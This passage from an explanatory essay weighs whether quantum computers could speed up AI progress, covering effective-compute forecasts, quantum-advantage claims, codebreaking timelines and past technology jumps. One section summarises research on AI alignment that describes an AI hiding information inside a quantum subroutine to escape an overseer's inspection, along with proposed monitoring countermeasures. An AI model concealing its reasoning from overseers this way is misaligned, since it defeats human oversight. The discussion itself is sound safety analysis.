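In *Quanta of Solace*, Aaronson describes the law as a claim about how hard it is to simulate the best quantum computer on a fixed classical one. He was reluctant to fit any curve to qubit counts that had not passed about 50. Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland told Quanta Magazine that classical chips and algorithms were improving too, which made it hard to call the trend doubly exponential. Google estimated that its 2019 calculation would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Three years later, Feng Pan and colleagues published a classical method that did the same task in about 15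 hours on 512 graphics processors.

The larger problem is that a chip can be hard to simulate without doing useful computing. Google's 2019 chip used 53 qubits and Willow has 105, so the number of amplitudes grew from 2^53 to 2^105, a factor of about 4.5 × 10^15. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading AI models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 × 10^15 in useful computing would equal about 22 years of growth, but Willow has no practical application yet.

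Ordinary objects can have as many states as a quantum computer. If 300 coins interact as they tumble in a box, a full description of the possible results needs 2^300 probabilities, but that doesn't make the box a powerful computer. Quantum amplitudes can cancel, unlike probabilities, but that helps only with a suitable algorithm.

A better test is what an extra qubit lets the user do. In Grover's search, it doubles the number of amplitudes and the length of the list that can be searched, but the search then takes 41% longer. In Shor's algorithm, doubling the length of the number being factored roughly squares the number of amplitudes and multiplies the steps by about eight. Neven's law would come closest to measuring useful power on tasks where a classical computer can do no better than simulate the quantum one. Some simulations of quantum dynamics may be such tasks, but training a language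 model is not.

### How AI forecasts use effective compute

Many AI forecasts are based on effective compute, which is the computing power used for AI multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses five times as much computing power and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then used trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending to project when a developer could afford that much computing. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, links investment in computing to the share of work AI can automate, and that share to economic growth.

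The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based its estimate on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers. For the second, they subtract 1 from the speedup factor and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. A speedup factor of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

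None of these models has a separate variable for quantum computing. A forecaster could count a quantum gain as a drop in hardware prices or an improvement in algorithms, and multiply effective compute by it. For now that multiplier would be 1, because no known quantum algorithm speeds up the training of leading AI models from start to finish. This is a good reason to leave quantum computing out of the central forecast, but not to give a breakthrough zero probability.

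### Sevilla and Moreno on AI alignment

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* (2019), Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, and the physicist Pablo Moreno asked the related question of whether people who try to make AI systems pursue the intended goals need to understand quantum computing. They concluded that most do not, though they called their work exploratory and warned that they might have missed something important.

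They treat a quantum computer as a black box that runs some algorithms faster, at most exponentially. It could therefore create a "compute overhang", in which known methods that were too slow suddenly become practical. They don't expect it to supply new ideas about what intelligence or safe behaviour is, and they think a lack of such ideas is the main thing holding back alignment research. But they worry that abundant computing power might favour AI designs found by brute-force search, which are harder to understand.

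The exceptions they found mostly concern monitoring. Measuring a quantum computer disturbs its calculation, so an overseer inspecting an AI's internal reasoning could see only the inputs and outputs of a quantum subroutine. An AI that hid information there could also plausibly claim that it was only using the quantum speedup. Sevilla and Moreno suggest adding a qubit, which the overseer could check, to flag forbidden behaviour inside the calculation. They also suggest giving quantum computers to the overseer but not to the AI, so that the overseer can run checks the AI can't anticipate, although they doubt that anyone could reliably enforce this.

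These concerns would become pressing only if AI systems did much of their reasoning on quantum hardware. Today's language models run on classical chips, and an overseer can record every number in them.

### What a quantum gain is worth in years

The table converts quantum gains into years of progress at two annual growth rates. The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for training compute alone. The fifteenfold rate also counts gains from better algorithms, assuming they cut the computing needed about threefold a year.

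| Quantum gain in training | At fivefold growth a year | At fifteenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the work becomes instantaneous | 24 days | 14 days |
| 50% of the work becomes instantaneous | 5 months | 3 months |
| All of the work becomes 10 times faster | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| All of the work becomes 1,000 times faster | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

The same gains equal more years of progress at the rate computing prices fall than at the rate training compute grows. Training compute grows faster because companies also buy more chips.

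Each row describes a one-time gain, which would bring every later milestone forward by up to the same amount, but progress would then continue at its old rate. That rate would rise only if the gains kept coming or if quantum computers sped up the research behind the next improvements. If better quantum hardware raised growth in training compute from fivefold to 5.5-fold a year, AI developers would be about seven months ahead of the old trend after ten years. But if quantum computers could help with only 10% of the work, even endless improvements would never put developers more than 24 days ahead of the fivefold trend.

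### Four ways a breakthrough could go

A forecast has to specify what the quantum computer can do, because that affects how it could speed up progress and how long the delay would be. The delays below are rough judgements, counted from the day a suitable machine exists.

| Breakthrough | Route to faster progress | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking only | none, and security costs may slow progress | damage could begin at once |
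| Better simulation of matter | new materials and medicines, and training data for scientific AI | 10 to 20 years for most products, less for data |
| Modest gains in optimisation | lower costs in transport, design and finance | a few years to adapt software |
| A new algorithm for training AI | more effective compute | years to build enough machines |

**Codebreaking only.** A machine large enough to break RSA-2048 could probably also run the largest standard calculation for FeMoco. Its use would therefore be limited to codebreaking only if such simulations have little practical value or classical methods keep up with them.

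Preparing for a quantum computer that can break current encryption costs money before one exists. In 2024 the White House estimated that American civilian agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on new encryption between 2025 and 2035, a figure that excludes national security systems and private companies. The upgrades are not always easy, cheap or quick, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. The work also takes engineers away from other projects.

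AI has recently made the problem more urgent. On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their encryption upgrades immediately, after AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in current encryption (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The NSA and two other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

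That same week Anthropic published a method that a quantum computer could use against some of the new encryption. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that the company said the method had no practical consequences for today's security systems. But if someone developed it into a workable attack, many organisations would have to replace their encryption twice.

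A government with a codebreaking quantum computer might also decrypt research it had intercepted from AI companies. That would help it catch up with the leaders in AI but would not speed them up.

**Better simulation of matter** is the most plausible way for quantum computers to accelerate progress, because better materials can improve the tools researchers use to find more new materials. The evidence is strongest for simulating how quantum systems change over time.

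Sevilla and Moreno asked whether quantum computers might improve classical ones by helping to find better materials for them. If this raised the annual growth in AI chips' performance per dollar from 49% to 54%, chips would be about ten months ahead of the old trend after ten years. But if a useful machine arrives in 2033, DARPA's target year, and a new material takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market, the first products would appear between 2043 and 2053. Quantum computers could have an effect much sooner by producing training data for scientific AI, but they would produce it slowly.

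**Modest gains in optimisation.** Researchers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, MIT and elsewhere reviewed 24 computing tasks, some in optimisation, with credible arguments for a large quantum advantage. They warned that loading data, correcting errors and reading out results could cancel the benefit in many cases, according to Lupa.cz's *Kvantový procesor s tisíci qubity, oprava AI modelů bez přetrénování, hybridní qubity*. Quadratic speedups would rarely save time on the machines now planned, so modest gains in optimisation probably depend on newer algorithms, such as Decoded Quantum Interferometry, or on much faster hardware.

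Even a success could be hard to see in economic statistics. If better schedules and routes made a tenth of the economy 2% more productive, total output would rise by 0.2%, or about five weeks of growth for an economy growing at 2% a year. A single airline or chip designer could still benefit a great deal.

Of the possible breakthroughs, a new quantum algorithm for training AI would affect AI forecasts most directly, but it has the weakest evidence. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because the conjecture is about random inputs and text is not random.

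In 100 days, a superconducting quantum computer that takes 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate can run about 50 billion of these gates one after another. Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, took about 7 × 10^23 classical operations. To train it on one such machine in that time, a quantum algorithm would have to cut the number of steps by a factor of about 14 trillion. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, 300 times the number of gates available, so the machine couldn't take in the text one token at a time. It would need far faster gates or a way to load and process the text in parallel.

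If a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a thousandfold speedup for all training arrives in time to matter, the average date of later milestones moves earlier by at most about a month (2% of 4.3 years). The median would hardly change, and the main effect would be to make very early dates slightly more likely.

### How the dates compare

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coder | medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
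| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | artificial general intelligence (AGI) | expert median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| IBM and Quantinuum | large fault-tolerant quantum computer | 2029 |
| Gershteyn and Alber | elliptic-curve codebreaking | 30% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

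The group's forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

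Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

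There are also reasons to expect later dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data suggesting that the length of real research tasks its AI can handle grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes rapid progress in 2027 seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%.

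The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 comes from a panel of experts and uses a demanding definition of AGI, in which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's report appeared.

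If the AI Futures Project is right, advanced AI will almost certainly arrive before a large quantum computer. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, the quantum computer will probably come first, and a codebreaking machine may also arrive before AGI.

### What the order would change

If advanced AI comes first, quantum computers will have played almost no part in causing the acceleration. They will be one of many technologies that AI helps to develop. A quantum gain would also equal fewer years of progress, because other progress would be faster. At the present pace, with training compute growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold gain equals 4.3 years of growth. If compute grew 25-fold a year, the same gain would equal 2.1 years. Automated researchers might find the missing training algorithm, but they might also find classical methods that remove the need for a quantum computer.

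If a large quantum computer arrives before AGI, human scientists will have years to use it with less capable AI tools. Any organisation that has not replaced its encryption by the time the computer arrives will be exposed. Sevilla and Moreno asked how AI development might change if only a few organisations controlled quantum computers. This concentration would matter most if someone then found a good quantum algorithm for training AI. Companies that already had many quantum computers could use it immediately, so AI developers could gain several years of progress at once. Without those machines, the discovery would take effect gradually, as companies built the hardware to run it.

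## Why is a breakthrough hard to foresee?

Quantum computers can improve steadily for years without doing anything useful, then become able to do several valuable tasks in quick succession. Their lack of uses today is therefore weak evidence about how useful they will be in the next decade. Announcements are also an unreliable guide, because classical computers have later matched some of the best-known demonstrations. The error rates of logical qubits are more informative, since they fall gradually before any application works.

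### How steady progress becomes sudden usefulness

Suppose a program has a billion operations and a single error ruins the result. If each operation fails with probability p, the program succeeds with probability (1 − p)^1,000,000,000.

| Errors per logical operation | Chance that the program succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
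| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |

Each row is a tenfold improvement on the one above. An engineer who cuts the error rate from one in 10 million to one in 100 million has made real progress, but the program still almost never works. Two more tenfold improvements make it work nine times out of ten.

Several of the best-studied tasks also need machines of similar size, so they could become possible at about the same time.

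| Task | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | 1,200 | 90 million |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals | 1,137 | 340 million |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | 1,459 | 1 billion |
| Break RSA-2048 | about 1,400 | 6.5 billion |

The RSA circuit has about 72 times as many gates as the elliptic-curve circuit, so it needs an error rate about 72 times lower. If errors fall tenfold each time the code distance rises by 2, the distance has to rise by about 4. Going from 21 to 25 adds only about 40% to the physical qubits in each logical qubit.

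Aviation had a similar threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. For years, planes became faster and flew further without affecting the record. When one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

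A forecaster who looked only at Atlantic crossings would have missed this jump. But Grace argues that people could have predicted a later one, when intercontinental missiles arrived in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes could have worked out that the record would jump once rockets were fast enough to make the crossing. Similarly, a forecaster of quantum computing can compare logical error rates and the number of working logical qubits with the published requirements for each task.

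### Why the number of physical qubits misleads

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) combine the number of physical qubits and their error rate into one score, the generalised logical qubit. It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code if each had to reach an error rate of one in 10^18. Fractions are allowed, so the score also works for machines too small to hold one such qubit. For N physical qubits with an error rate of p per two-qubit gate,

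score = N / [4 × log(√10 × p / 10^−18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]².

The 0.01 is the approximate error threshold of the surface code. As p approaches it, the score falls to zero, no matter how many qubits the machine has.

| Error rate per gate | Physical qubits for a score of 1 | Score of a 1,000-qubit machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 47,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | about 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1.1 |

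By this measure, 1,000 qubits with an error rate of 0.01% are worth more than 40,000 with an error rate of 0.5%.

A chip can also have more qubits than anyone uses at once. In October 2026, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the company BlueQubit, claimed in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* to have achieved a quantum advantage on IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip. Their circuits used 61 of its 120 qubits.

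### Sycamore and the 10,000 years

In 2019, Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to do a calculation that the company expected would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The task, random circuit sampling, produces strings of zeros and ones that have almost no use. Researchers choose a circuit at random, run it many times and measure all 53 qubits, which gives one 53-digit string per run. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies.

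To score the output, a classical computer calculates the probability that a perfect machine would have produced each string. The score is the average of those probabilities, multiplied by the number of possible strings, minus 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00 with probability 70% and each other result with probability 10%. For a perfect machine, the average is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52, and the score is 4 × 0.52 − 1, or 1.08. Strings chosen by coin toss average 0.25 and score 0. On large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1. Over millions of runs, Sycamore scored about 0.002, which is low but clearly above zero.

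Calculating those probabilities for the largest circuits was the very task that Google considered infeasible. Its researchers therefore estimated the score from smaller and simplified circuits. Others later calculated it directly and confirmed the estimate, according to Hangleiter (2026) in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*

The estimate of 10,000 years was much less accurate. IBM replied within weeks that its Summit supercomputer could do the calculation in 2.5 days. In 2022 Pan and colleagues simulated it in about 15 hours. In 2024 Google's own researchers estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about six seconds.

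Researchers at Google, Quantinuum and the University of Science and Technology of China have since sampled larger or more accurate circuits, on up to 98 qubits. Hangleiter knows of no classical simulation that has matched any of these experiments, although the Chinese one from 2021 may be possible to simulate. He concludes that quantum computers have achieved an advantage in sampling, but fewer than half of the researchers he informally asked agreed. He thinks many had dismissed this line of work after the simulation of Sycamore.

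The scores of the larger experiments are still extrapolations. Some fast classical programs can also get a high score without reproducing the quantum state, by exploiting a weakness in the test that appears when noise is strong. Hangleiter finds that the newer machines have low enough noise for the score to be trusted, while Sycamore was at the limit. The claim about Sycamore therefore no longer holds, but the broader claim about sampling looks sound.

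### Google's echoes

In 2025 Google used its Willow chip for a task whose output is a single number instead of a list of random strings. The chip runs a circuit, disturbs one qubit and runs the circuit backwards. Without the disturbance, all the qubits would return to their starting state, so measuring a different qubit shows how the disturbance has spread. Physicists call the result an out-of-time-order correlator. In the harder, second-order version, the chip runs the circuit forwards and backwards twice, and many contributions to the result interfere.

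This result is easier to check than random strings because two good quantum computers should get the same number. Google's researchers could also compare the chip's results with classical calculations on smaller circuits. For 65-qubit circuits, the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026) cites Google's estimate that Frontier would take 3.2 years per circuit, about 13,000 times as long as the chip's 2.1 hours.

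Classical methods have so far failed to match Google's Quantum Echoes experiment. In April 2026 Google researchers reported that another method also fails, in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026). Google has an interest in that conclusion, but other assessments support it. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) finds strong evidence that typical correlators are hard for classical computers to compute under the right conditions. Aaronson considers the experiment a strong candidate for a verifiable quantum advantage, and Hagar makes it the only exception in his list of failed claims.

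The claim became less secure in November 2026. In *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026) calculate both versions of the correlator in polynomial time for typical circuits whose qubits form a line. Chaos usually makes a system hard to simulate, but here it suppresses all but the leading contributions, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. On deep circuits, its results were clearer than those of Google's experiment. In *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026), a second group proved that a classical computer can calculate the simpler correlator efficiently when the qubits form a line.

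Willow's qubits form a grid, and Liu and colleagues leave that case open. Grids are often much harder than lines, as with the Fermi-Hubbard model, so Google's claim still stands, but the result is not yet useful. Google's *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) sets out three criteria for a practical advantage: an accurate measurement, no feasible classical method, and information that someone needs. For the third, it offers only a proof of principle that recovers unknown properties of a simulated physical system.

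### IBM's 70 logical qubits

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced another sampling experiment, which used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates and took about 15 minutes (IBM, 2026). "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research.

The main advance was in verification. Researchers can efficiently check the output of a large Clifford circuit. The team measured how accurately the machine ran one, then added T gates intended to put the circuit beyond the reach of classical computers. They placed these only where the gates would not disturb the error checks. The checks flagged errors about as often as before, so the team could infer that the hard circuit's fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect state, was at least 0.284.

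The claim that classical computers couldn't keep up lasted only weeks. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) published *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. The experiment's 70 qubits formed an open chain, with gates only between neighbours. A simulation that follows the circuit through time may have to track 2^70 amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues instead started at one end of the chain and processed each qubit's whole history before moving to the next. Regardless of the number of T gates, they never had to hold more than 2^35 numbers in one table, which fits in the memory of eight graphics processors.

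With 256 graphics processors, they calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes. They project that producing equally good samples would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum computer needed, though they did not run that calculation. Their results also agreed with the fidelity IBM had reported. As with Sycamore, the quantum computer had worked as described, and the mistake was underestimating what a classical computer could do.

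IBM and Chicago then changed the experiment. The revised version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, by Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), uses 64 qubits in a ring, with 314 T gates and a fidelity of at least 0.349. A ring has no free end to start from, so the sideways method needs far more computation. Manabe and his two colleagues joined as co-authors and think their method can't handle the new circuit. It helps that the people who defeated the first version have examined the second, but outsiders still need to test the new claim.

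The "70 logical qubits" in the original announcement also need qualifying, because the experiment detected errors and discarded the affected runs instead of correcting them. In the revised version, only about one run in 2,600 survived. A circuit with twice as many chances for error would keep about one in seven million, so this approach can't support the billions of operations that codebreaking needs. Martiel and colleagues accept that error detection alone will not scale indefinitely. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) notes that people use "logical qubit" loosely, and recommends asking what the logical error rate is and whether adding physical qubits lowers it.

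### How two old forecasts turned out

Inside Quantum Technology's *Quantum Computing Forecast to Improve AI Systems Within Five Years* summarises a Wall Street Journal article in which experts and business leaders said quantum computers could significantly improve AI within about five years. Peter Chapman, then IonQ's chief executive, said they could "soon" produce digital assistants with a true awareness of context. The article dates from before April 2020, since it gives Arvind Krishna the job title he held before becoming IBM's chief executive that month, so the five years had passed by spring 2025.

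Digital assistants did become much better at understanding context in those years, as predicted, but the improvement came from language models that companies trained and ran on classical chips. The prediction about quantum computing did not come true. The word "could" makes the forecast hard to score strictly, which is a good reason to give it little weight.

Sevilla and Riedel made a forecast that we can check. They took the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, assumed that both would keep improving exponentially, and combined them into one measure, generalised logical qubits. They gave a proof of concept for fault-tolerant computing less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2026, with a median date of 2030. They gave a machine able to break RSA-2048 less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2039, with a median date of 2050. They considered the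 model optimistic, partly because it combined the best qubit count and the best error rate even when these came from different machines.

They defined the proof of concept as a score above 1, and by that definition the first forecast was right. IBM's 1,121-qubit chip from 2023 would score only 0.28 even if every qubit had an error rate of 0.1%. In 2024, Google's Willow chip stored a logical qubit whose error rate fell as the code grew. That might count as a proof of concept under a looser definition, although Willow did not compute with the logical qubit.

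The forecast for RSA-2048 is now out of date, although its deadline is 13 years away. Sevilla and Riedel set the threshold at a score of 4,100, which takes about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. That was reasonable when the best design needed 20 million. Gidney's 2025 design needs under a million at the same error rate, and a machine of that size would score only about 250. A quantum computer could therefore break RSA-2048 while falling far short of the threshold. Their trend also covers only superconducting machines, so it would not reflect a breakthrough with ions or neutral atoms.

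### How often technologies jump

To study sudden progress, researchers at AI Impacts collected possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a reward. They then looked for measurements with enough historical data. Across 38 trends, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, 39 of them at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps interrupted trends that were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of a hundred years or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

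On average, each trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump, so this is a loose upper limit. Pooling all the years of data gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, but that includes thousands of years with poor records.

The kind of measurement also matters. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a jump of at least a hundred years. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its job had such a jump. The samples are small, but the pattern fits quantum computing. A quantum computer could suddenly raise the record for breaking encryption keys, but it is less likely to cause a jump in computing power per dollar, which depends on everything people use computers for.

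A 1% chance per decade is a sensible starting point for a jump in general computing power from an unidentified cause. It is a poor estimate for codebreaking, where we know the algorithm and roughly how large the machine must be. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they also relied on new physics, a threshold and heavy investment. But Grace notes that by the time people recognised nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, so forecasters have had decades of warning about quantum codebreaking.

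### Discoveries that nobody can schedule

A new algorithm can appear without a visible trend leading up to it. Gidney's 2025 design reduced the number of qubits needed by a factor of twenty. If the largest machines double in size every 1.75 years, hardware alone would take about seven and a half years to match that saving. Tang's algorithm for recommendations, by contrast, removed an exponential quantum speedup that many people had considered secure. The possibility of such discoveries is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, not to move it earlier.

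A breakthrough can also come where established theory seemed to rule it out. After 1957, physicists understood the leading theory of superconductivity to mean that it was impossible at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. After an unexpected discovery in 1986, the record rose to about 125 degrees within two years. The limit on Grover's search is more secure because it is a mathematical theorem, whereas the belief that no quantum algorithm can greatly speed up AI training has not been proved.

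### Incentives and secrecy

Companies benefit when a breakthrough seems close. In the Wall Street Journal article, Julie Love of Microsoft called the potential effect on AI models "a real selling point" for business customers. IBM's announcement described its sampling problem as classically intractable, while the revised paper predicts that simulation times will change as classical methods and hardware improve. In *A Hamiltonian that was solved with a pencil in 1931*, Hagar criticises two demonstrations that IBM and Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced in 2026. The press treated them as important steps, but he argues that a graduate student with a laptop could reproduce them in an afternoon. Experiments that are easy to simulate help check that a machine works, so these may still have been worthwhile, but they are not evidence that the machine can do something new.

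Secrecy could hide progress, because a government that can break codes gains most while its targets keep using them. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered the method now called RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors announced it, and the agency kept his work secret until 1997. The group that announced new elliptic-curve circuits in March 2026 also withheld the details.

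No public evidence shows that anyone has a secret codebreaking quantum computer. An algorithm is easy to hide, but it would be hard to hide a building-sized superconducting machine and the orders placed with specialised suppliers to build it. A machine that used 10,000 atoms as qubits would be easier to conceal. A halt in publishing can be a clue to secret work, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. That clue is less reliable in quantum computing, where researchers may withhold an attack on encryption simply to protect the public.

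Secrecy makes it harder to predict when encryption will become unsafe. It matters much less for forecasts of technological acceleration, because a machine that only a spy agency can use does little for anyone else's research.

### Signs to watch for

The numbers in this table are judgements about when a forecaster should change their mind.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Number to watch for | What it would change |
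|---|---|---|---|
| Logical gate error | 7 in 100,000, for Clifford gates on two logical qubits | below 1 in a million for every type of gate, Toffoli included | programs of about a million operations become realistic |
| Logical qubits running together | 64 with 314 T gates, keeping one run in 2,600 | 100 qubits and a million operations, without discarding most runs | earlier dates for codebreaking |
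| Useful result that survives challenge | none | two years of open attempts to match it classically | a stronger case for faster science |
| Speedup in AI training | none | ten times faster than classical hardware of equal cost | AI forecasts move earlier by about 1.4 years |

A low gate error rate matters most if it keeps falling as the error-correcting code grows. An error rate of one in a million is too high for codebreaking, but a few more increases in the code's distance could make it low enough if each one cuts the rate tenfold.

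Running 100 logical qubits for a million operations would test decoding, magic states and control together. These are the main reasons that Gershteyn and Alber's forecast includes a readiness lag, which is seven years in the middle case. If a forecaster cut the lag to three years after seeing such a machine, the expected date of a codebreaking machine would be four years earlier.

A useful result should go unmatched by classical computers for two years. Most earlier demonstrations failed that test, since Hagar counts nearly all of them as matched within 18 months. The result should also be one that scientists or companies wanted before anyone thought of using a quantum computer to get it. A new prediction about a material, confirmed by laboratory measurements, would be much stronger evidence than another sampling record.

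To count as a speedup in AI training, a quantum method would have to make the whole job faster, from loading the data to reading out a model that performs as well as the classical one. Running a small quantum circuit inside a classically trained model would not qualify. The earliest sign would probably be a published algorithm with a full count of its operations, which could appear before any machine can run it. Without such an algorithm, even a much larger quantum computer would be no reason to change a forecast of how fast AI training improves.
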